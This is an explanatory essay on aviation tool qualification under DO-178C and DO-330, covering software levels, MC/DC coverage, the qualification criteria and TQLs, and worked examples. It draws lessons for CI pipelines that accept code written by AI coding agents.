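# Tool qualification under DO-330 as a precedent for trusting automated test evidence

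## How airborne software is approved, and what a CI pipeline does

In tool qualification, a company shows an aviation authority that a software tool is fit to take over a job that a person would otherwise do or check. The tool might be a program that runs tests and records their results. DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations*, sets out what the company must show. It accompanies DO-178C, the main document authorities use to judge the software on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, wrote both documents together, finishing them in 2011 (the European editions are numbered ED-215 and ED-12C).

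Outside aviation, many software companies accept new code based on the results of a continuous-integration (CI) pipeline, which automatically builds and tests each change and reports pass or fail. AI systems now write much of that code. To judge whether aviation's rules hold any lessons for these pipelines, we first need to understand how both work.

### Objectives, activities and evidence

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C through an advisory circular, a published statement of what the agency will accept. The circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness regulations. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance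 Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) sets much the same terms for Europe, but also requires that any alternative give an equivalent level of software safety and be approved by EASA for the product in question.

The guidance consists of objectives, activities that could satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that an applicant (the company asking for approval) must produce. For example, one objective is that source code conforms to the project's coding standards. An engineer could meet it by reading each file against a checklist of forbidden constructs. The evidence is a record of what the engineer read and found, which the applicant files with the project's verification results.

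Applicants must meet DO-178C's objectives, but they have some choice in how. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA that recast DO-178C as an explicit argument, point out that applicants may substitute other activities if the authority agrees. This leaves room for tools, since running a program that scans the same files for the same constructs is another activity aimed at the same objective. Holloway and Graydon also found that the guidance seldom explains why a particular set of objectives should be enough. An applicant therefore shows conformity with an agreed list whose reasoning is mostly unwritten.

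The applicant first sends the authority a plan for meeting the objectives, then undergoes audits at set stages, and finally files a summary of what it did. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes a chain of oversight in which accredited evaluators judge the developer's evidence and the authority oversees the evaluators.

### Software levels

The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, a grade from A to E. A separate safety assessment assigns the level based on how a software malfunction would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. The table lists the levels and the number of objectives at each, as given in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025), with one example per level from the International Federation of Airworthiness.

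| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths and loss of the aircraft | Flight controls | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Braking | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, physical distress | Flight management | 62 | Statement |
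| D | Minor: slight loss of capability or comfort | Maintenance data recorder | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | In-flight entertainment | 0 | None |

Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the same totals. The examples are only typical, and AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which covers the previous edition, puts fuel management at Level B and radio communication with air traffic control at Level C. Level E has no objectives to meet, but the developer must still justify to the authority why the software belongs there.

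The number of objectives rises unevenly from Level D to Level A. At Level D the applicant essentially has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements and runs properly on the target computer. Level C adds 36 objectives, many of them about the layers between those requirements and the finished program, such as the detailed (low-level) requirements, the architecture and the source code. Level B adds seven more. Level A adds two: the strictest of the coverage measures described below, and a check on any machine code that the compiler generates with no counterpart in the source.

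### Review, analysis and test

Applicants verify software by review, analysis and test. In a review, a person reads a requirement, a design or a piece of code and judges it, usually with a checklist. An analysis, such as a calculation of the longest time a routine can take, should give the same answer whoever carries it out. In a test, an engineer runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected output.

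Under DO-178C, a test's expected result has to come from the requirements. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a signal that must switch on when altitude exceeds 2,500. A faulty program that switched at 10,000 would still pass tests at 25 and 32,000. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 establish the threshold, but an engineer would only think to write them after reading the requirement. According to official guidance reprinted in the tutorial, people who write tests by looking at the code tend to treat whatever it does as correct, and they cannot notice a requirement that the programmer never implemented.

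Even a full set of requirements-based tests can miss code that no requirement called for. Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Engineers run the requirements-based tests, record which parts of the code they reached, and investigate the parts they missed. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), a shortfall indicates that requirements are missing or that the program has behaviour nobody specified. Any additional tests must also come from requirements, so an engineer may not write a test merely to run a missed line.

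DO-178C uses three main grades of structural coverage. To see how they differ, suppose a program deploys an engine's thrust reverser only if the aircraft is on the ground, the throttle is at idle, and the pilot has pulled the lever.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, so a single test with all three conditions true is enough, because it runs the "deploy" instruction. Decision coverage requires the whole expression to be true at least once and false at least once, so it also needs a second test, with the aircraft in the air. If the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" between the throttle and lever conditions, both tests would still pass.

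Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds the demand that each condition be shown to change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. For three conditions joined by "and", Hayhurst and colleagues give a minimum of four tests:

| Test | On the ground | Throttle at idle | Lever pulled | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Deploy |
| 2 | False | True | True | Do not deploy |
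| 3 | True | False | True | Do not deploy |
| 4 | True | True | False | Do not deploy |

Tests 3 and 4 both expose the mistaken "or", since the faulty program would deploy the reverser in each. Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added input. An expression with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. For 36 inputs, which is within the range that Hayhurst and colleagues report for real avionics code, the minimum is 37 tests, compared with about 69 billion for every combination. At 100 tests a second, the full set would take nearly 22 years.

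Engineers measure MC/DC against the code that exists, so it cannot reveal a condition that the programmer left out. If the throttle check were missing, only a test written from the requirement would find the fault.

Independence means that the person who checks an item is not the person who wrote it. Rapita Systems counts 33 objectives that need independence at Level A, 21 at Level B, 8 at Level C and 5 at Level D. Other published tables run three lower at every level, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in either case the step from C to B is 13, which matches the list in Holloway and Graydon. At Level B, for example, independent checkers must confirm that the source code complies with the detailed requirements and must confirm the statement and decision coverage. Much of the extra assurance at Level A comes from a change in who does the checking, since between Level C and Level A the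 total number of objectives grows by nine while the number that need independence grows by 25.

### One change, from agent to merge

Avionics teams have also tried continuous integration, and Umer cites pilot projects under the previous edition of DO-178 that reported good results. But it is mainly used for ordinary commercial software, where usually no authority approves the product and each company decides which checks a change must pass.

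Suppose an online shop miscalculates a discount when an order mixes two currencies. An employee gives the bug report to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code over many steps with little human direction. The agent copies the shop's code, then finds and edits the faulty function in the copy. It may also add a test for the reported case. It then submits the edit as a proposed change, which most teams call a pull request, and the submission starts the pipeline.

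The pipeline first builds the software. A clean machine fetches the exact version of the code being proposed, along with the outside libraries it needs, and compiles it or otherwise prepares it to run. If the build fails, the pipeline normally stops.

Next, the test runner executes the project's tests, which may number many thousands for a large product. Each test calls part of the shop's code and compares the result with a value the test's author specified in advance. Here, a test might place a mixed-currency order of known size and expect a discount of exactly 12.50. The runner records each test as passed, failed or skipped, then exits with a status code, which by convention is zero if nothing failed. Later stages of the pipeline usually use only this code, not the individual results.

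Many pipelines also measure coverage during the test run, usually as the share of lines or branches that the tests executed. Line and branch coverage correspond roughly to statement and decision coverage. The team sets the threshold, perhaps 80%, and may treat a shortfall as a failure or only as a warning.

The pipeline then shows a single result beside the proposed change, typically a green tick or a red cross. After a red cross, the agent can read the error log, edit the code and resubmit, as often as its operators allow. After a green tick, the change is ready to merge into the main copy of the code, from which the company builds its product. Company settings determine what happens next. Some teams require a named person to read and approve the change. Others let it merge automatically, so the new code may be merged without any human having looked at it.

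Most parts of a CI pipeline resemble parts of the DO-178C process, but the links between them are looser. The pipeline itself doesn't require anyone to trace a test back to a written requirement. The agent that fixed the discount may also have written the test used to approve the fix, whereas DO-178C's independence rules would not let one engineer do both at the higher software levels. How much a passing run proves about the code is a large, separate question.

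The volume of code that arrives this way is already high. Google reported in April 2026 that AI had generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% in autumn 2025 (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) put the share for software as a whole at half in July. Both figures cover all AI-written code, so they probably overstate what agents produce with little supervision, and Google added that its engineers had approved the code in its count. Approving that much code requires a lot of reading, and a study reported in November found that verification had not kept up (Cawley, 2026, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*).

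Avionics engineers and software teams both have to decide when a machine's "pass" can replace a person's check. An avionics engineer can compare test results with expected values by eye or have a program do it. If a program does it, aviation authorities require that somebody check its output or that the applicant qualify the tool. A software team can read an agent's change line by line or merge it once the automated checks pass, and for most teams only their own settings govern that choice.

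## When a tool must be qualified, and how strictly

Section 12.2 of DO-178C sets out when applicants must qualify a tool, and both the FAA and EASA refer them to it. An applicant must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C calls for and nobody verifies the tool's output. Otherwise, the applicant may use the tool without qualifying it.

In *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, which compares the tool rules in three safety standards, Lawford points out that "verify" here means DO-178C's usual reviews, analyses and tests. The tool's output has to pass the checks that DO-178C would require if a person had done the work by hand, so an engineer who skims the tool's log and finds it plausible has not verified it.

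In *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, a talk on tools that prove software correct, Cofer (2015) said qualification is meant to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. A reviewer who reads thousands of lines against a checklist will miss some violations, so a tool that replaces the reviewer is in principle good enough if it misses no more than the reviewer would.

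An applicant qualifies a tool for one project at a time. DO-178C limits a tool's certification credit to "the context of a specific airborne system", according to the definition quoted in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the user group for the RTCA and EUROCAE software documents. Many vendors sell packages of qualification evidence with their tools, but each buyer still has to show that the tool suits its own project.

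### Deciding whether a tool needs qualification

The Forum wrote its paper because developers of unmanned aircraft had complained that the rule limited their use of helpful tools. The paper is informational and binds nobody, but it turns the rule into a short decision procedure:

1. If the applicant does not use the tool to show compliance with an objective, the tool needs no qualification.
2. If the tool could put an error into the airborne software, it needs no qualification as long as someone verifies its output independently of the tool.
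3. If the tool could only fail to detect an error, it needs no qualification as long as someone independently verifies its output and, in doing so, confirms the activity that the tool took over.
4. In all other cases, the applicant must qualify the tool.

Whether a program that checks source code against a project's coding standard must be qualified depends on how its output is used. At one company, programmers run the program on their own work, and a reviewer later reads every file against the checklist. The company cites only the reviewer's records as evidence, so the procedure ends at step 1. Another company cancels the review and submits the program's report as evidence. The program cannot alter the code, so the procedure moves to step 3, where the exemption is hard to use. If the report lists no violations in 400 files, the company can confirm that only by searching the files itself,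 which is the work it wanted the program to do. The second company will therefore have to qualify the program.

Step 2 is more useful in practice. A code generator turns design diagrams into source code, which an engineer can compare with the diagrams. Tests of the finished program can also verify a tool's output, which is why most projects don't qualify their compilers.

However, verifying a tool's output earns less credit than qualifying the tool. Pothon (2015) compares the two approaches for code generators in *Dissimilar tools*, a consultant's analysis of projects that use two tools for one job. An applicant who qualifies the generator may, with enough qualification effort, claim credit towards some of the testing objectives as well as the source-code reviews. If the generator is left unqualified and the applicant checks its code instead, the applicant gets credit only for those checks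 and must do all the testing.

The wording of the rule also leaves unclear whether a team must qualify either of two independently written tools if it runs both on the same input and accepts a result only when they agree. Lawford thought that, read literally, DO-330 required qualification of neither, since each tool checks the other's output. Cofer told an audience of researchers that at least one probably did need it. Pothon said that an unqualified tool earns no credit, so several unqualified tools earn none either. But he added that authorities had sometimes accepted a pair of unqualified tools for simple jobs, such as comparing a new file of test results with an old one. Members of the Forum had debated the subject without reaching agreement, and the proposal for a joint paper was withdrawn. An applicant who wants to rely on two agreeing tools would be wise to ask the authority first.

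### From two classes of tool to three criteria

DO-178B, the 1992 edition, sorted tools into two classes. A development tool could put an error into the airborne software, and if the applicant did not verify its output, the tool had to meet the same objectives as that software. A verification tool could only fail to detect an error, and the applicant had to show that it met its operational requirements (the user's statement of what it must do) under normal operating conditions.

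The joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee that wrote DO-178C met from March 2005 to November 2011. According to Holloway and Graydon, its instructions were to stay compatible with DO-178B unless that would make the guidance inconsistent with current practice. Tool qualification was one of the areas the committee changed substantially.

One reason, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), was that the class names misled people about what a tool did. A test-procedure generator is an example. A test case states the inputs and the expected result, and a test procedure lists the steps to run it. A program that writes procedures from cases looks like a development tool because it produces something new. But the procedures never go on the aircraft, so the worst the program can do is write a faulty procedure that lets a bug through. It therefore belongs with the tools that can miss errors.

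The objectives for airborne software also suited tools badly. One example in the same 2012 comparison is stack overflow, in which a program exhausts the memory reserved for its work in progress. This could disable a control system during a flight, but a tool can usually just be restarted. Developers and authorities interpreted such objectives in different ways when they applied them to tools.

Pothon later listed several failures of a code generator that do not harm an aircraft. If the generator crashes, there is normally no code to install. If it writes code with broken syntax, the compiler rejects it. Wrong comments do not change what the program does, and unused data makes the program less efficient, but it still meets its requirements. The dangerous failure is code that departs from the design and gets past every later check.

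Another problem was that the old class of verification tools did not distinguish between a tool that replaced a single check and one whose results were also used to justify skipping other checks. Cofer quotes an explanation that applicants might use their confidence in one verification activity to claim relief from objectives that the activity did not directly address.

The committee wanted more use of tools because it considered them potentially more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis, according to *DO-330/ED-215*, Pothon's (2013) guide to the new document. Applicants had to show that a tool was at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced. The Forum for Aeronautical Software similarly gives tedious, detailed and repetitive tasks to tools and leaves others to people. That division is believable for a job like finding every use of a forbidden construct, where the rule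 is exact and the difficulty is staying attentive. It gives less support to automating a judgement about whether a requirement makes sense.

The committee moved the instructions for qualifying a tool out of DO-178C and into DO-330. A supplement to DO-178C, like those it wrote for particular programming techniques, would have tied the instructions to aircraft, and vendors often sell one tool to several industries. DO-330 therefore relies on another document to set the qualification level. According to Pothon, any industry can adopt DO-330 by saying so in its own standard, defining its own criteria and matching them to the five levels. The three criteria below are for airborne software.

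### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C assigns each tool that needs qualification to one of three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its result to justify eliminating or reducing other work. That work may be a different verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
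- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, and criterion 2 does not apply.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, or TQL. The FAA's circular gives these combinations:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, with other work cut on the strength of its result (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
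| Miss an error, with no other work cut (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding level, with 76 objectives, and TQL-5 is the least, with 14. Most tools are TQL-5, according to the Forum.

Under criterion 1, each software level has its own TQL, from TQL-1 for Level A to TQL-4 for Level D. The Forum's example of a TQL-1 tool is a generator that produces Level A source code from diagrams when nobody checks the code against the diagrams for accuracy and completeness. The same generator would need only TQL-4 if it produced code for a Level D maintenance recorder. An error in the generated code can become an error in the aircraft, so the tool should be qualified with a strictness proportional to the harm its output could do.

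Under criterion 3, the required level does not vary with the software level, so the coding-standard checker needs TQL-5 on both Level A flight controls and Level C flight management. Its credit covers one objective, that source code conforms to standards. The test-procedure generator is also a criterion 3 tool, with credit only for the objective that test procedures are correct. Pothon explains that the committee initially meant to keep TQL-5 as rigorous as the old treatment of verification tools, to avoid discouraging their use. A checker's mistake also affects the aircraft less directly than a code generator's. It can cause harm only if a programmer makes an error that the checker and every later check miss.

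If a single program has one function that generates code and another that produces a report, the applicant can propose a different TQL for each, or leave one unqualified. Pothon notes that this requires a protection mechanism to stop the less trusted function from affecting the output of the more trusted one. Without it, a fault in the report function could corrupt the generated code.

Developers also use tools to build and test the tools they want to qualify. DO-330 has a simpler scheme for these supporting tools, without Criterion 2. A supporting tool that could put an error into the tool being qualified needs the same TQL as that tool, and one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5.

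The applicant proposes the TQL in its plan, and the authority reviews the proposal. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, tells them to confirm that the level fits both the tool's use and the software level. An applicant can also argue for a lower level than the table gives. DO-330's supporting notes on such requests cover how significant the claimed credit is and how likely other activities are to catch the same errors. DO-178B had a similar note that was difficult to apply, and in 2013 Pothon was unsure whether the new version would be used more.

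### One static analyser, two claims

Suppose a company uses a static analyser, which examines source code without running it, to find arithmetic overflows in Level A flight-control software. An overflow occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space the program has set aside for it. DO-178C's objective that source code be accurate and consistent covers overflow, among other things.

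On the company's first project, reviewers stop looking for overflows by hand, and the company submits the analyser's report for that part of the objective. Engineers still run every test they would have run without the analyser, including tests that feed extreme values into the program. The analyser writes nothing that goes on the aircraft, so criterion 1 does not apply. The analyser could miss an overflow, but the company claims credit only for the code that it examined. Criterion 3 therefore applies, and the company must qualify the analyser to TQL-5.

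On its second project, also at Level A, the company uses the same version of the analyser with the same settings. It now also proposes to skip some of the extreme-value tests, because the analyser has reported that no overflow can occur. Pothon gives this use of a static analyser or proof tool, to justify eliminating certain tests, as an example of criterion 2, so the company now needs TQL-4. By the count in Lawford's slides, TQL-4 adds 24 objectives to the 14 at TQL-5.

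Criterion 2 can apply when a team uses a tool's output to justify reducing a development process, as well as when it drops tests. For example, programmers might cite the analyser's report as their reason for leaving out code that would have caught an overflow during flight. Lawford's own example is a team that proves its code conforms to the low-level requirements and then decides it doesn't need unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code separately.

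The company used the same analyser on both projects, so the difference in qualification level comes entirely from the company's claim. But the claim affects the qualification level only for software at Levels A and B, the two highest. On Level C flight-management software, both uses would need TQL-5.

It may seem strange to ask for more evidence about a program that is no more likely to be wrong than before. Pothon justifies the difference by comparing verification to a series of filters, where an error that gets through one may be caught by the next. When an applicant claims the wider credit, it removes one of the filters on the grounds that the tool is thorough enough to make it unnecessary. (The guide prints "criteria 3" at this point, but the higher level that Pothon is explaining belongs to criterion 2.)

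Suppose, using invented figures, that the analyser misses one overflow in 100 and the extreme-value tests miss one in 10. If their misses are unrelated, only one overflow in 1,000 gets past both. Without the tests, ten times as many get through, and the analyser alone would have to miss only one in 1,000 to make up the difference. TQL-4 requires more evidence about how the developer specified and checked the tool, but the table doesn't set a maximum miss rate. If the tests tended to miss the same overflows as the analyser, dropping them would do less damage than these figures suggest.

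A company may be unable to reach TQL-4, often because it bought the analyser and the vendor will not share its development records. TQL-5 requires no records from the vendor. The simplest solution is to qualify the analyser to TQL-5, accept the narrower credit and keep running the tests. DO-330 also allows the company to supplement the vendor's data to meet the TQL-4 objectives.

Pothon describes a slower route that uses the tool's service history. The company first qualifies the analyser under criterion 3, then runs both the analyser and the tests and records what each finds. If the tests never find an error, the company can offer that record as additional evidence for TQL-4 and ask to drop the tests. However, the tests may have found nothing because the programmers made very few overflow errors, rather than because the analyser caught them all.

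Another option, which Pothon suggested in his 2015 analysis, is to run two dissimilar analysers, each qualified to TQL-5, instead of one qualified to TQL-4. The two could not share any code, even in their libraries, and the company would have to show that neither could interfere with the other. This was Pothon's own view, and the Forum had failed to agree in this area, so a company could not assume that its authority would accept this approach.

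The distinction between the two claims also affects tools qualified before 2011. The FAA's circular covers an applicant that has such a tool and wants to declare its older software equivalent to DO-178C. If the applicant had qualified the analyser as a verification tool under DO-178B, it could keep using its old qualification process for the first claim, which needs TQL-5, but it would have to requalify the analyser under DO-330 for the second.

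## What evidence regulators accept for a qualified tool

The number of objectives that the evidence must meet under DO-330 depends on the tool's TQL, rising from 14 at TQL-5 to 76 at TQL-1. At TQL-5, the applicant tests the tool from the outside and needs nothing from its developer, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software describes as "a full black box approach". TQL-4 adds evidence of how the developer specified and tested the tool, and from TQL-3 to TQL-1 the evidence also covers the tool's design and source code.

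### The 14 objectives at TQL-5

Holloway and Graydon went through the objectives level by level in their NASA study of DO-178C and DO-330. The TQL-5 objectives fall into four groups.

| Group | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Using the tool (6 objectives) | Establish the need for qualification and the TQL; write the tool operational requirements; install the tool where the project will use it; show that the installed tool meets the requirements; show that the requirements are correct; show that the tool meets the project's needs |
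| Configuration management (2) | Identify the version of every item; archive the items and control which release the engineers use |
| Quality assurance (2) | Have an independent reviewer confirm that the team followed its plans; hold an independent review of whether the finished set of items is complete and matches the records |
| Dealing with the authority (4) | Establish communication; agree on the means of compliance; provide the evidence; analyse the tool's known problems |

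Most of the other work depends on the operational requirements, because the applicant tests the tool against them. Pothon explains that these requirements need to describe only the functions the project relies on.

A tool can meet all of its requirements even when those requirements are poor, so DO-330 separates verification, which compares the tool with its operational requirements, from validation, which asks whether the requirements and the tool suit the job. DO-178C leaves out validation because the engineers responsible for the wider aircraft system validate the requirements they pass down to the software team. A tool has no such engineers above it, so its user has to validate both the tool and its requirements.

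The committee wanted TQL-5 to be no harder to meet than the old requirements for verification tools, but it added an analysis of known problems, which an applicant may struggle to do without the vendor's help. According to Pothon, the committee added this analysis because a known limitation might reduce the credit the applicant could claim.

### A coverage tool, step by step

Suppose a company is writing Level A software to control the thrust reverser described earlier, and buys a tool to measure MC/DC. The requirements and tests below are invented, but each step corresponds to one or more of the 14 objectives.

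The tool copies the source code and adds recording instructions to the copy. Engineers run their requirements-based tests on the copy, and the tool reports which statements and conditions the tests covered. They also run the same tests on the original code, which the aircraft will carry. The tool therefore cannot put an error into the airborne software, but it could report untested code as tested. The company does not drop any other work because of the report, so criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5.

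The company first declares the tool in its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which it sends to the authority. A TQL-5 tool needs no separate qualification plan, but the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists what the project's plan must contain. The plan must describe the tool's functions and interfaces, list the qualification data the company will produce, and specify who is responsible for what. It must also cover any special considerations, such as the tool being a commercial product or how the company will ensure that the tool behaves deterministically.

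The company then writes the operational requirements:

1. The tool shall list every statement that no test executed.
2. For each decision in the code, the tool shall name every condition that the tests have not shown to change the outcome by itself.
3. The tool shall combine recordings from several test runs only if they all come from the same version of the code.
4. The tool shall do all this for code built with the project's compiler at the project's settings.

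Next, the company installs the tool on the machines its engineers will use, with the same operating system, compiler and settings. Pothon compares this operational environment to the target computer of airborne software, since each is where the program has to work.

An engineer tests the installed tool against the requirements. The four tests tabulated earlier give full MC/DC for the reverser. It deploys in one test, and in each of the other three a single false condition keeps it closed. The engineer can run the tool on different selections of these tests to check whether it detects the missing coverage.

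| Recordings given to the tool | Report that the tool should produce |
|---|---|
| All four tests | No gaps |
| All except the test in which the pilot has not pulled the lever | Lever condition not shown to change the outcome |
| Only the three tests in which the reverser stays closed | "Deploy" statement not executed; none of the three conditions shown to change the outcome |
| Two tests from one version of the code and two from an edited version | An error message and no combined result |

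The engineer works out the expected reports by hand from the definition of MC/DC before running the tool. Leaving out the lever test is especially informative because the remaining three tests still make the whole expression both true and false, so a tool that mistakenly measured only decision coverage would report no gaps. The full set of four tests would not expose this fault, because the correct report for that set also shows no gaps. A realistic set of test cases would also need expressions with "or" and "not", nested expressions, and the other constructs in the project's code.

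Validation could still uncover a problem after the tool has passed every test. Suppose some of the project's code combines several conditions and stores the result in a variable, but the tool only recognises decisions inside "if" statements and loops. If the company had written its second requirement as "for each 'if' statement", the tool would meet it and could still report full coverage of a program with untested conditions.

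The company has two chances to notice this. A reviewer compares the requirements with the credit claimed, which is MC/DC for the whole program, and should see that "if" statements are only part of what that covers. Someone also runs the tool in its operational environment to confirm that it does everything the project needs, and trying it on real project code could expose the gap.

The company also asks the vendor for a list of known bugs. Suppose the vendor reports that the tool sometimes treats two conditions on the same line as one. The company could add a coding rule against such lines, or have engineers check those lines by hand and claim no credit for the tool there. If the vendor refuses to share its list, the company has to rely on public reports and its own experience.

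Finally, the company archives the tool, its settings, the requirements, the tests and the results so that others can repeat the work. Independent reviewers confirm that the team followed its plan and that the records are complete. This check can be part of the same review for the airborne software. The company reports the outcome in the project's closing summary and lists the tool's version in the project's development environment record.

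A team may want to run its tests on a desktop simulator instead of the flight computer. Pothon says the simulator needs qualification at TQL-5 if the team uses those tests to show that the software is compatible with the flight computer. The team can run a representative set of tests on both machines and compare the results. It may then use the simulator alone, but only for the kinds of test where the comparison has shown that both machines would detect the same errors.

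### From TQL-4 to TQL-1

The objective totals for TQL-5 and TQL-1 come from the Forum, and the total for TQL-4 comes from Lawford's count. Subtracting the objectives that Holloway and Graydon describe as new at the two highest levels gives the totals for TQL-2 and TQL-3.

| Level | Objectives | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| TQL-5 | 14 | The user's requirements, tests and validation |
| TQL-4 | 38 | Requirements for the whole tool, with tests covering all of them |
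| TQL-3 | 70 | Detailed design, source code reviews, statement coverage of the tool's own code |
| TQL-2 | 74 | Decision coverage, with independence for 16 objectives |
| TQL-1 | 76 | MC/DC, with independence for 11 more objectives |

At TQL-4, the developer has to write tool requirements that describe every function, including those the user never asked for. Many coverage tools, for example, let a programmer exclude a line from measurement by adding a special comment. At TQL-5, the user could easily overlook this feature and never write a requirement about it, whereas the developer of a TQL-4 tool has to document it and analyse whether it could interfere with what the user needs.

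The developer must also specify how the tool responds to errors and test those responses. According to Pothon, the aim is to prevent wrong output. For example, if the disk fills up halfway through a test run, the coverage tool should stop with an error message instead of producing a report from damaged recordings. The developer may specify a general response without listing every possible failure, but then needs extra tests to show that the tool handles abnormal conditions.

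TQL-4 also requires formal plans, change control and a stricter review of the user's own operational requirements, which must be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. DO-330's description of this review omits the word "verifiable", and an applicant asked whether it could ignore that quality. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) explains that it could not, because an applicant must achieve an objective in full. The coverage tool's second requirement would count as verifiable because an engineer can work out the right answer for any given decision, but a requirement like "The tool shall measure coverage reliably" would not.

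TQL-3 adds 32 objectives, the largest increase between levels. The developer has to break the tool requirements down into low-level requirements and an architecture, trace the source code to them, and show that the code follows a coding standard. The tests must exercise every statement in the tool. Holloway and Graydon found that these requirements closely parallel those for Level C airborne software, where DO-178C also begins to require evidence about the program's internal structure.

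TQL-2 and TQL-1 together add only six objectives to those of TQL-3, and much of the extra rigour comes from having someone other than the developer do the checking. TQL-2 requires this independence for 16 objectives that could be met without it at TQL-3, and TQL-1 requires it for 11 more. The coverage requirements also rise, as they do for airborne software at Levels B and A.

TQL-2 also requires the tool's low-level requirements and source code to be verifiable. TQL-2 and TQL-1 each add an objective on external components, meaning software that the tool uses but its developer didn't write, such as the operating system's routines for reading files. At TQL-2, the developer must define the interfaces to these components correctly and completely. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise every function the tool uses in these components. Unlike DO-178C at Level A, DO-330 does not require the developer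 to examine machine code that the compiler adds with no counterpart in the source.

Qualifying a tool at these levels costs about as much as getting the airborne software approved. Pothon thinks code generators and similar tools that generate configuration files may be the only tools that ever need criterion 1. For a code generator, the tool requirements must state every rule for translating a design into source code. The developer then reviews the rules and tests that the tool applies them correctly. This lets the applicant do some work once, during qualification, instead of repeating it for every new version of the airborne software. In one scenario in DO-330's supporting notes, the generator's qualification and checks on a representative set of input files replace tests of the generated code against its low-level requirements.

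### Tools used to qualify tools

A developer who needs MC/DC for a TQL-1 code generator will probably measure it with a coverage tool. Under the rule described earlier for supporting tools, the coverage tool needs only TQL-5, while the compiler that builds the generator would need TQL-1. Neither tool needs qualification if someone verifies its output.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) notes that the rule on supporting tools applies only when the tool they support is at TQL-1 to TQL-4. If the developer of a TQL-5 coverage tool uses a script to compare the tool's reports with the expected ones, the developer does not have to qualify the script. The authority therefore accepts that the evidence for a TQL-5 tool may come from unqualified programs.

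### Dividing the work with a vendor

Commercial tools do not fit the scheme neatly, because a vendor writes the tool before any particular user has stated requirements. DO-330 therefore splits the operational requirements into two parts. The vendor writes a general version and tests the tool against it, and the user adds its own project's needs and limits. Pothon summarises the usual division of work as follows.

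| Work | Vendor | User |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on qualification and the TQL | | All |
| Operational requirements | General version | Project's additions and limits |
| Installing the tool | | All |
| Verifying the tool against the operational requirements | All, using the general version | |
| Validating the requirements and the tool | | All |
| Designing, building and testing the tool (TQL-4 and above) | All | |
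| Planning, configuration management and quality assurance | For its own work | For its own work |
| Dealing with the authority | | All |

A vendor's qualification kit contains the vendor's share of this evidence. For the coverage tool, a kit might include general requirements, several hundred tests and the results from the vendor's own machines. This saves the company from inventing test cases, and a vendor that sees many customers' code has probably thought of more awkward expressions to test than the company would.

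The company still has to show that the kit matches its own use. If the vendor ran its tests with a different compiler, the results may not apply, so DO-330 strongly recommends that the vendor's test environment represent the user's. The company must also do its own validation, because a kit without errors could still leave the gap described earlier if the tool recognises only decisions in "if" statements.

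### Protection and service history

DO-330's notes suggest several ways to protect a tool's functions from each other when an applicant qualifies them at different levels. The developer can give each function its own memory and processor time, divide the tool into separate parts, or switch off a function that the project doesn't need. The developer describes the protection mechanism in the tool's design and plans how to verify it, and a reviewer confirms that it works. These rules apply only if the tool has at least one function above TQL-5. A coverage tool that also draws charts has no such function, so it would not need a protection mechanism.

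Protection also matters when a company uses a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. Suppose an unqualified generator writes source code from diagrams and a qualified checker compares the code with the diagrams. The checker must cover every objective that applies to the generator's output, and the company must run it under suitable conditions. The company must also show that the generator cannot interfere with the checker and that one error would not affect both. If both tools read the diagrams with the same library, and the library interprets an "or" symbol as an "and", the generator will write the wrong code and the checker will not detect the error. Where the objective requires independence, the two tools need a higher degree of separation.

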